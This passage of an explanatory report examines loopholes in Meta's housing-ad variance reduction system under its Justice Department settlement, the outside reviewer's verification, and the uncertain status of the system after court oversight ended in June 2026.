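Imana and colleagues also identified two loopholes in the settlement that they did not observe Meta using. One is that the measure counts impressions, not people. If Meta showed an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex would receive half the impressions, and the variance would be zero if the audience were evenly divided. They attribute the fall in reach in their tests to impressions becoming scarcer and more expensive, not to this loophole.

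The targets also count ads rather than the people who see them. Up to 19% of the larger ads may exceed a race variance of 10%, and Meta may choose which. To estimate how much this could matter, the researchers examined about 33,000 political ads that ran on Meta's platforms in 2024, assuming that housing ads vary in size in a similar way. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions, and Meta could in theory exempt all of those ads and still meet the target. At the 5% threshold, it could exempt the largest 39%, which accounted for 90.3% of impressions. Setting separate targets for small and large campaigns would close this loophole.

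### The reviewer's findings

The Justice Department concluded in January 2023 that the system would "substantially reduce the variances" for housing ads, and Meta's Austin presented it as progress worth making before there was agreement on what fairness in advertising means. Both claims concern variance, and the outside tests support them on that point.

Guidehouse published reports on five reporting periods and verified that Meta had met its targets in each. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the Justice Department's consent. In the fifth report, Guidehouse recalculated every result from totals that Meta supplied, and its results matched Meta's. This rules out arithmetic mistakes but not errors in the totals. Imana and colleagues object that the firm ran no test ads and received no data on costs, so it could not have found the fall in reach.

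Guidehouse did test parts of the process with synthetic data. It found that Meta's method of sampling the eligible audience, which aims for 6,000 people per ad, introduced no bias by sex or race, but that the results were sensitive to Meta's rule of assigning people to a race only when BISG gives a probability above 50%. Guidehouse accepted the rule because researchers, companies and regulators commonly use it. That is a weak defence, because nearly half of the North Carolina voters the same rule classified as Black were white.

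Guidehouse also noted that Meta leaves an impression out of its figures if it cannot place the viewer in a known area, if the area has too few residents for BISG, or if the ad's daily audience is too small for the privacy noise. The noise can also make an ad with few impressions look more balanced than it is, because Meta does not let a group's count fall below zero. Guidehouse calculated that the omissions were too small to change its conclusion for that period.

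### After 27 June 2026

Court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026, four years after the court approved the settlement. Meta's duty to run the system ended with it, unless the parties agreed to an extension. The Justice Department's promise not to sue over the same allegations also ended with the oversight, although the department permanently gave up the claims it had in 2022.

There appears to be no public report that the parties extended the agreement or ended it early, or that Meta has switched the system off. The agreement called for a new reviewer's report every four months. The Justice Department's page on the case lists none after the fifth, which Guidehouse updated in December 2024, but the department last updated the page in January 2025. Meta's announcement of the system includes no notice that it has ended, but Meta last updated the announcement in December 2023.

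Meta now has less reason to fear a lawsuit from the federal government over unequal ad delivery, because federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. Keeping the system could also be a legal risk, because it changes bids to alter the racial mix of an ad's audience, and the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion treats changes made for that purpose as intentional discrimination. But that opinion concerns employment law and does not bind the courts, so a private plaintiff could still sue Meta under the Fair Housing Act if its housing ads again reached some groups much less than others.
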